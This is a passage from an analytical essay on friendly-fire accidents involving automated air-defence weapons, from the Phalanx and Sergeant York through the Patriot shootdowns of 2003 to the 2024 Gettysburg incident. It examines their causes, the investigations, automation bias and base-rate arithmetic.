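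There is little reason to blame Jarrett's crew for choosing automatic mode. Missouri's crew made the same choice during the Silkworm attack, switching their four guns from standby to automatic, and those guns did not fire. Neither crew could easily have foreseen that one ship's defence against missiles would trigger another's. Each system was reasonable on its own, but the chaff was designed to look like a target on radar, and Jarrett's gun used radar to find its targets.

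### Yūgiri, June 1996

The Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii on 4 June 1996 (3 June in Hawaii). The aircraft was towing a target for Yūgiri's Phalanx gun during the RIMPAC exercise. It approached from the ship's left at 700 feet and 340 knots, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The gun hit the aircraft instead of the target, and the aircraft's engines caught fire. Both crewmen ejected, and a boat from Yūgiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the other man had only scrapes.

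Japanese officials said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the towing plane, and one official at first suspected a mechanical failure, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). In October, the Japanese investigation instead blamed human error. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position. The investigators also faulted the captain for not catching the mistake.

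Naval Gazing says the radar locked on to the A-6 instead of the target, and adds that the operator ordered fire before the plane was clear. The two explanations are compatible. A towing plane always arrives before its target, and from the ship it looks much like an attacking missile because it is fast, low and getting closer. A Phalanx with permission to fire at that point would probably choose the plane, so the crew had to withhold permission until the plane had gone past.

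How long they had to wait depends on the length of the cable, about which the sources disagree wildly. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the plane. A senior Japanese defence official gave the length as 100 yards in The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996). Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), a page that users edit, has 5.5 to 6 km. At 340 knots the plane covered about 191 yards a second. If it had flown directly over the ship:

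| Length of cable | Delay between plane and target | Plane's position when target comes within 2,000 yards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 yards | 0.5 seconds | 1,900 yards away, still approaching |
| 2.5 miles (4,400 yards) | 23 seconds | 2,400 yards past the ship |
| 5.5 km (6,015 yards) | 31 seconds | 4,000 yards past the ship |

The figure of 100 yards for the tow cable is almost certainly wrong. The Seattle Times noted that planes tow such targets as much as three miles behind them, and the other accounts also give distances in miles or kilometres. A 100-yard cable would have made the exercise reckless from the start, because the gun would have had to distinguish between two objects half a second apart.

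With 2.5 miles of cable, the plane passes overhead about 10 seconds after it comes within 2,000 yards, and the target reaches the same range about 12 seconds after that. The gunnery officer could have waited until the plane was overhead, checked its position by radio or, in the clear weather, by eye, and still had time to give the order. He had the authority and the time, and could have asked for the information, so the investigators' finding amounts to a lapse in supervision.

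The gun's rule also contributed. The gun followed it exactly, on correct readings, and selected a friendly aircraft, which meets the definition of a specification error. But this gap in the rule was well known, and the exercise depended on the crew to fill it, as the T5 torpedo depended on a U-boat's crew to dive. Yūgiri's crew had a much easier task than the U-boat's. The reported findings do not mention the programming that was supposed to protect the plane. It may have failed, the crew may not have set it, or the officials may have been describing the procedure instead of a feature of the gun.

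Later versions of the Phalanx have an infrared camera. The Navy added it mainly for use against small boats, but The War Zone notes that it also lets an operator look at an object before firing. That would help an operator who is in doubt and has 20 seconds, though it would not have helped on Yūgiri if the officer gave his order without looking.

### The Sergeant York and the reviewing stand

The US Army tried to put similar automation on a tank chassis with the Sergeant York, also called DIVAD, a pair of 40 mm guns for shooting down planes and helicopters. Its computer would find and rank targets. According to Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), soldiers would do little more than switch it on and pull the trigger when the computer signaled. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* reported that the Pentagon cancelled it in August 1985, after spending $1.8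 billion and producing 65 guns.

According to a popular story, the Sergeant York once turned its guns on a crowd of officers and officials who had come to watch it. In the best source, *The Sergeant York gun*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Adam (1987) warns that not all the published stories about the gun "are necessarily true". His first example is a report that the turret swivelled toward nearby reviewing stands at Fort Bliss on 4 February 1982 and sent the audience running for cover, though he does not say that the report is false.

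Later accounts differ on the date of the demonstration. Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* places it after the 1984 tests and reports that members of Congress were in the audience and that there were several minor injuries in the scramble. Today I Found Out's *Forgotten History* keeps the 1982 date and adds that a Ford executive blamed water damage from washing the vehicle beforehand. It also points out that an operator still had to give the command to fire.

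The Army was having trouble with the gun at the time. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Army had abandoned its planned reliability tests because the prototype it received was unacceptable. This makes the story easier to believe but does not confirm it, and we can safely say only that the press reported such an incident in 1982. Even if it happened, it would not count as a weapon striking its own side, because in no version of the story did the gun fire at the audience.

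A second story, in which the radar locked on to a latrine fan, has better support. Washington Monthly credits it to Michael Duffy, a reporter for the trade publication Defense Week. Officials from Ford, which made the gun, telephoned him to ask that he call the object a "building fan" or "exhaust fan", a request they were unlikely to make if there had been no fan. The mistake is also easy to explain, because the gun's Doppler radar detected motion and a spinning fan resembles a helicopter's rotor. The designers had used rotating blades as a proxy for a helicopter and had apparently not allowed for other rotating objects on the ground.

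### Lohatlha, October 2007

The deadliest accident with an anti-aircraft gun in this period happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatlha, an army training centre in South Africa's Northern Cape. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured. News reports called the weapon a "computerised gun", and the accident gained a reputation as a case of a robot killing its operators.

Defence minister Lekota gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). He said eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and were firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews had set all of them to manual, a mode in which they aim the gun at the target and clamp the barrels in position. In electric mode the barrels can move, but only within boundaries stored in a computer.

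The gun at the right-hand end of the row jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, it swung all the way to the left, pointing along the row, and one barrel fired a short burst. The shells hit the next gun and killed or injured soldiers along the whole row.

Accounts of the burst vary. An early report, *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (Mail & Guardian, 2007), describes the gun firing hundreds of shells until it ran out. Lekota gave 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel of this type of gun normally fires about 550 rounds a minute, or 9 a second. At that rate, 15 to 20 shots take about two seconds and eight take just under one, so the times may have been swapped between the two accounts. In either case, nobody on the neighbouring guns had time to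 react.

A board of inquiry under a retired general blamed a mechanical failure. It found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor control (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army took the guns out of use, and the board recommended a redesign for safer handling.

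Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company, had suspected the software. He told ITWeb soon after the accident that he had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defence guns in the 1990s and had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials. The testers had put a steel pole on each side of the gun, with a rope between the poles, and the gun knocked them down. He had also heard that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated it anyway, and did so without Oerlikon's help because the country was under an arms embargo.

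Young's evidence shows that guns of this family could swing out of control under power, but it is not evidence about what happened at Lohatlha, where the crews were using manual mode and investigators found a broken part. A software error on one morning would not easily explain the sheared pins in nine or ten other guns. The mechanical explanation is much stronger, though the reported findings do not explain what force turned the gun once the connection broke. It could have been a motor or the recoil of a single barrel, which pushes on one side of the mount.

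After the board reported, Young turned to criticising the lack of end-stops, which are physical blocks that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. According to Engelbrecht, Young believed that nobody had installed them and considered this negligence. End-stops would have stopped the swing and cut off the mount's electrical and hydraulic power. This argument is better than the one about software because it does not depend on what made the gun turn. As Lekota described it, the computer's boundaries applied only in electric mode, and the clamp was the main safeguard in manual mode. Once the mechanism that held the gun had broken, only a physical stop could have kept it pointing at the range.

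The accident was an execution failure, because the gun did not hold the direction its crew had set and no targeting rule was involved. It would also be a supervision lapse if the people in charge had end-stops available and left them off. The police and the board both found no negligence, but the public could not check how they dealt with the end-stops. In January 2008, Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* quoted the minister's spokesman as saying that the full report was unlikely to appear. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition party was still asking for the report under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, and wanted to know why the pins that limit the gun's firing area had not held the gun.

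## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A targeting rule was central to two shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, though none played a part in the deaths at Lohatlha. Batteries of Patriot missiles, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard the two aircraft. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The evidence is unusually good because the British published a summary of their inquiry and a US Army psychologist wrote about the American side for years afterwards, though the fullest American reports are classified.

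### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. An engagement has roughly five stages:

1. The radar detects an object and follows it.
2. A computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria cover the flight path and other properties, including whether the object answers IFF.
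3. A symbol for that class appears on the screens. The crew can open a separate display to check details such as speed.
4. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
5. The interceptor flies to the target, and the operators can still abort it on the way. The newest interceptor in 2003, the PAC-3, switched on its own seeker near the end and destroyed the target by hitting it.

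John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls learning from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer could run the battle because it would fire only in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was acceptable. Patriot's missiles fly through the same air as friendly aircraft, and the Army initially told units not to use automatic mode.

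That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that in both wars against Iraq, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's only assigned task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Crews were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, so they had no reason to fire at anything the computer had correctly classified as one. Both jets were in danger because they appeared on Patriot's screens as missiles.

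### RAF Tornado ZG710

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Kevin Main and David Williams were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. They had just begun their descent and were at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit their Tornado and killed them instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

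*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley's review of the Army's work on fitting Patriot to its operators, says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. The British figure of a minute is more reliable, because those investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing. Even a minute left the crew little time. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if a target is a real anti-radiation missile, waiting may allow it to destroy the radar and kill the crew.

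The Tornado's IFF probably did not respond because its power supply had failed. Ground crew had tested its encrypted code, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. Yet the investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF responded to any query during the mission. They also found that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning, and they rejected the idea that the navigator had switched the IFF off. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew thought theirs was working and so had no reason to use it.

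Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's system. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis supervised by Nancy Leveson, describes Mode 1 as a double-check that the crew lacked. Mode 1 could have served that purpose only if the Tornado's fault was confined to Mode 4. A dead power supply would presumably have disabled both codes, and loading Mode 1 would then not have saved the aircraft.

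The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. That relay was too slow for checking one track in one minute, which explains why nobody corrected the crew that night. But McCarthy points out that headquarters could have used the relay beforehand to tell the crew to narrow the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the crew could have entered the changes by hand. The missing equipment therefore doesn't explain why the criteria were still so broad.

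### Criteria for every anti-radiation missile in the world

Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad", the Ministry of Defence found, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's descent met them. The exact criteria are secret, but invented figures show how covering more missiles can bring in aircraft that resemble none of them:

| Invented example | Speed | Angle of dive |
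| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile A | 400–600 knots | 5–10° |
| Missile B | 1,000–1,500 knots | 30–60° |
| Criteria that cover both | 400–1,500 knots | 5–60° |
| Jet descending to land | 450 knots | 12° |

The jet dives too steeply for missile A and flies far too slowly for missile B, but it falls inside their combined ranges. Each missile a designer adds can only widen those ranges. Patriot's software may have been subtler, but it would still have had some form of the same problem.

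The inquiry wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. But intelligence about an enemy's weapons can be wrong, and a battery with narrow criteria would not recognise a missile that nobody expected. In this war, the American batteries' record of engagements shows no benefit from the broad criteria. By Hawley's count, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so the only "anti-radiation missile" they fired at was the Tornado.

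The Tornado would have survived with a working IFF, but classifying the shootdown as a sensor error understates the flaw in the rule. The rule treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, which is reasonable only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. According to the Defense Science Board, Mode 4 IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises. A rule used around many friendly aircraft should tolerate one that does not reply.

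### The F-16 that fired back

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radar missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may not have known the radar belonged to a Patriot battery and "did the right thing".

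The HARM went where the pilot sent it, so by these accounts the hit was ordinary friendly fire, though the Patriot's automated system prompted the shot. The incident also shows that Patriot's problems extended beyond the two shootdowns. The air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, writes that "more than a few" aircrews had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard or call frantically for help to make a Patriot radar break its lock.

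### The F/A-18 of 2 April

Navy lieutenant Nathan White named Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home, UPI (2003) reported. Just after midnight on 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. According to CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the Navy, an early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly, but Patriot was tracking them as unknown, and its software had not matched the two sets of tracks.

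Then a ballistic missile appeared on Patriot's screens. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of the next few seconds. One battery reported the missile to battalion headquarters, which accepted it as real. A second battery, closer to the front, also detected the missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the missile was real.

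According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, after the Tornado shootdown commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. The officer at battalion headquarters now ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the standby setting was the only thing keeping the automatic system from firing, so the order caused it to launch the missiles that killed White.

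The accounts differ on what the computer had detected, though in each the hit began with a sensor error. CNA writes that Patriot misclassified one of the jets as a missile. Hawley says that interference between radars created a false track, and that the PAC-3's seeker then found White's jet while searching for a missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* offers a way to reconcile them. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track, which would make the "missile" a by-product of tracking a real jet.

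If this is right, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have produced both reports. Suppose each battery wrongly displays a missile on one friendly flight in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will make the same mistake on one flight in a million. If interference between their radars causes the errors, both will be wrong on about one flight in 1,000, because the second battery will nearly always agree with the first.

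### Warnings, and a battery that held its fire

Patriot crews had seen false missile tracks before the war. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, draws on his time as a television reporter with the battalion that later shot down White. He was in its operations centre in Kuwait when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting, "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army briefing he quotes, a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

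Riggs had left the battery by the night of the shootdown, and his account relies on unnamed sources. They told him that the second F/A-18 also appeared as a missile on the screens of another battery, about 100 miles to the south. Officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they checked the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White displayed fifteen missiles at once. Its crew had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system.

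If the sources are right, the information needed to save White was on another screen, where the track data would have shown his jet flying much more slowly than a ballistic missile. CNA faults the operator for not examining that data before giving the order. Riggs's sources say the missiles launched before anybody could. Both may be true, because an officer who thinks he is only preparing to fire will expect to have time to check afterwards.

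The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missiles in flight, according to Hawley, who thought this unfair. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley has the better argument, because the officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and he had seconds to act. He had the authority to prevent the hit, but little suggests that he also had the understanding and the time, and he would have needed all three for his inaction to count as a lapse in supervision. Nobody can settle the details because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

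### Nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1, which is slightly low:

friendly flights per enemy missile = 41,000 ÷ 9 = about 4,600

Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Iraq also fired six missiles that Patriot crews did not fire at because of where they were going to land. Including those six makes the ratio about 2,700 to 1. By any of these figures, enemy missiles were extremely rare.

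When the thing that a system looks for is this rare, even a tiny error rate produces a large share of mistakes. This is the base-rate problem. Patriot's error rate per friendly flight was:

2 ÷ 41,000 = about 1 in 20,500, or 0.005 per cent

Patriot thus left more than 99.99 per cent of friendly flights alone. But the few mistakes have to be set beside only nine correct engagements:

friendly share of engagements = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) = about 18 per cent

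If Patriot engages all nine enemy missiles, other error rates would give these results:

| Friendly flights engaged by mistake | Expected mistakes in 41,000 flights | Friendly share of engagements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as happened) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

The error rate for aircraft that came near a battery was higher, because many of the 41,000 flights never did. But several batteries could track the same flight. The Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, which is about what 41,000 flights and 60 batteries would give if every battery saw every flight once. By either count, a failure too rare to show up in a normal test could be expected in a month of war. A tester would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a mistake, more than the coalition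 flew in the whole war, to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 20,500.

The same number of errors would have been a very low error rate in the war Patriot was designed for. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, two friendly aircraft would have been about 0.2 per cent of the engagements. Crews who trained for a heavy attack therefore learned to trust the system more than was warranted in the war they fought.

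The missile symbols themselves were much less reliable than the engagements. Riggs writes that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared. Taking 200 as an illustration, and counting all fifteen Iraqi missiles as one track each:

chance that a missile symbol is real = 15 ÷ (15 + 200) = about 7 per cent

This is rough, since several batteries could detect the same missile. Still, the batteries fired at only two friendly aircraft, so something must have been filtering out nearly all the false tracks. In some cases, crews did this by waiting. Patriot operators may have trusted the system too much, but they did not shoot at everything it classified as a missile.

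### What 2 out of 11 can establish

The 18 per cent figure, now standard, comes from Hawley's 2007 review. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three incidents in 12 engagements, apparently because it counts the F-16 as both an incident and an engagement. Hawley's count is better because Patriot never fired at the F-16.

The sample is also very small. For 2 out of 11, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share is about 2 to 52 per cent. Even that range assumes the engagements were independent, although the commanders had changed their procedures between the first shootdown and the second.

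Even with a larger sample, the share would be a poor measure of Patriot's safety, because it depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired no missiles, the same two mistakes would have made the share 100 per cent. The number of mistakes per friendly flight is a better measure, but with only two mistakes, that rate is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 170,000.

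Luck could easily have hidden the problem in 2003, because a system that causes two friendly shootdowns on average in a war of that size still has about a 14 per cent chance of causing none. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, but one short war was weak evidence that the system was safe. Hawley writes that the Army came out of that war complacent, despite anecdotal reports of close calls.

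The two shootdowns prove that such accidents could happen, and the inquiries can explain how, but the numbers cannot show that Patriot was worse than other weapons or than people. CNA calculates that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the same campaign, or 17 per cent, and its examples include pilots who chose their own targets.

### Hawley's causal chain

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the shootdowns. "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" he wrote, and described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom and then one minute of panic. Hawley's team read the inquiries' documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They concluded that the operators' inattention was the last link in a long chain:

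1. Designers automated as much as they could and left the operators to handle the rest. They paid little attention to what the rest would be or whether people could do it.
2. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the findings did not reach the crews' training or procedures.
3. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".
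4. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions.
5. Crews came to the war with automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what the machine recommends.

The second link is the most damaging, because it shows the Army had evidence of the fault. Hawley had also warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

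The British inquiry likewise found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not covered how to identify false alarms. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air defence system and argues that organisations can use the same technology very differently, so doctrine and training may build in automation bias or reduce it.

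Hawley's team, however, put this causal chain together knowing the outcome. The crews in the nine successful engagements had the same training and the same trust in the system, and hesitating might have let a missile through. Automation bias also explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a threatening symbol, no IFF reply and no outside source to consult, so even a sceptical crew might have fired.

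### Criteria, IFF, training or software

The investigations emphasized different parts of the problem. The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributing factors, starting with the criteria, but did not say which mattered most. The Defense Science Board put the failure of Mode 4 first and was "puzzled" that nobody had ever made a robust repair. Hawley stressed training and the operators' role.

*Machine Failing* traces both shootdowns to the way the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software in 1985 and used the waterfall method, in which the customer fixes the requirements first, the contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when major changes cost too much. In an interview for the study, Hawley recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it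 anyway because it had already spent the money.

This accounts well for faults that people knew about and did not fix, but less well for the Tornado's power supply or the communications equipment in transit. Hawley is also a main witness for both the training and software explanations, so their agreement is not independent support. On the false tracks, *Machine Failing* accepts that a rival theory, that complex systems fail unpredictably, fits the F/A-18 case better than its own. That may concede too much, because if Riggs is right, soldiers in Jordan and Kuwait had seen false tracks before the invasion, so the problem was known and the Army had failed to spread the news.

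The explanations compete less than they seem to, because the conditions multiply. With invented figures for the Tornado's kind of accident, suppose that IFF fails on 1 flight in 100, that 1 flight in 50 matches the criteria while a battery is watching, and that a crew facing both conditions fires 1 time in 8:

expected shootdowns = 41,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/8 = about 1

Making any one of these conditions ten times rarer cuts the expected number of shootdowns tenfold. Investigators who agree on all the facts can therefore name different causes, and each will be right that their own fix would have worked.

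In the Tornado shootdown, the easiest condition to change was probably the criteria. Developing a new IFF system or training a force better takes years, but McCarthy's account implies that a radio message and some typing could have narrowed the criteria before the war's first night. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the easiest condition to change was the order that fired the missiles. If the launcher had needed a separate command to shoot, the officer would have had the second look he expected.

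### What the Army changed

The first fix, putting the launchers on standby, failed within two weeks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could hit before a unit received permission to fire. Hawley writes that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat, and that it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

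The head of RAF Strike Command wanted British crews to check their IFF with a controller after every take-off, and wanted the Tornado to have a cockpit warning for every possible IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that the RAF was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's performance against missiles "a substantial success" and made three main recommendations to prevent further shootdowns:

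- Repair Mode 4 IFF and add other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- Connect air defence systems better, because batteries, ships and early-warning aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks.
- Give operators more control over what the system does, with new software, displays and training to support it.

CNA doubts that giving a person the final decision is enough. People took part in both shootdowns, and CNA argues that commanders reduce mistakes more effectively by making judgements earlier, when there is time to think. The Tornado shootdown supports this. Nobody in the control station could do much in one minute, but planners had weeks to route aircraft away from the batteries and narrow the criteria. Greater operator control would have been more useful in the F/A-18 shootdown, provided the officer understood what his order would do.

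The Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, along with a larger command post meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley's team took part in the test and found that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent". According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance.

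Ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, he credited the Army with accepting that the system is not always right. Decisions to fire now received more oversight, and trainees practised handling incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

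Hawley gives no figures for those tests, so there is no way to calculate how much safer Patriot had become. He had also spent decades arguing for better training, so he may have been inclined to find it inadequate. But he also concluded that he no longer knew what adequate training would be for someone who has to watch a nearly autonomous system through long, uneventful periods and then correct it within seconds. He thought that expecting people to do this reliably was in many respects unreasonable.

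## Aircraft shot down over the Red Sea and the Gulf, 2024–2026

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked for better IFF, better links between the units that track aircraft, and more control for operators. By December 2024 the US Navy had a version of all three. The ships and jets around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman used Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4 IFF, and shared their positions over a data link called Link 16. A ship's captain decided whether to fire. Yet on the night of 21–22 December, one of those ships, the cruiser Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18F from the carrier and narrowly missed another.

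The Gettysburg accident is a fair test of the Board's remedies because the Navy had adopted them and was using them in combat. It is not evidence of whether the Army had fixed Patriot, because Gettysburg used a different air defence system, Aegis.

The Navy released a 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, with many of its conclusions blacked out. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, gives the most detailed timeline drawn from it. Shukla misdates the report's release by eight months, so the smaller details need some caution, but news accounts of the report agree on the main sequence.

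### The night of 21–22 December 2024

Gettysburg commanded air defence for the strike group, but had rejoined it in the Red Sea only three days earlier. That evening Truman's jets made the group's first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area for about a year. The Houthis answered with missiles and drones sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
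| --- | --- |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg loses Link 16, which stays down until just after 21:00 |
| 18:17 | Truman launches the strike |
| 18:21 | An E-2D radar aircraft reports three possible cruise missiles, 175 nautical miles away |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| 21:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft land, but some fighters, tankers and the E-2D stay up |
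| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24–23:26 | Gettysburg fires at the first, and about 40 seconds later at the second |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's watch officer gives no order to cease fire |

Both tracks were F/A-18Fs coming in to land. The first, a tanker that had just refuelled the second, was down to 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the tanker's two crew members watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit.

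The second jet was five nautical miles behind, or about a minute at that speed. Its pilot lit the afterburners and manoeuvred, and the missile passed one to two plane lengths behind it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as 100 feet, which is consistent with the jet's length of about 60 feet. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it. The ship's helicopter was approaching the deck when Gettysburg fired the first missile. Nobody had warned the helicopter's crew, who were wearing night vision goggles, and they were still close by when the ship fired the second.

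### Two tracks marked "unknown"

In 2003 the Patriot's computer had displayed a missile symbol. Gettysburg's screens showed the jets only as "unknown", and the crew concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

Several problems together left the jets without a label. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that the helicopter could land, and the E-2D's radar was faulty. The ship's IFF had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors who described old IFF data staying on the screen, Mode 5 replies not appearing, and replies that did not match tracks from the group's other sensors. Mode 5 faults in the watch officer's logbook averaged eleven a day in the week before the accident. In the last five hours, the crew reset the system five times and did not report it to the strike group, although standing orders required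 every ship to have working IFF.

The operators who then took over the watch did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025), and Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

A little arithmetic shows how much depended on that missing piece of news. Suppose that a jet's own transponder fails on 1 flight in 100. If the failures are independent:

chance that both transponders fail = 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

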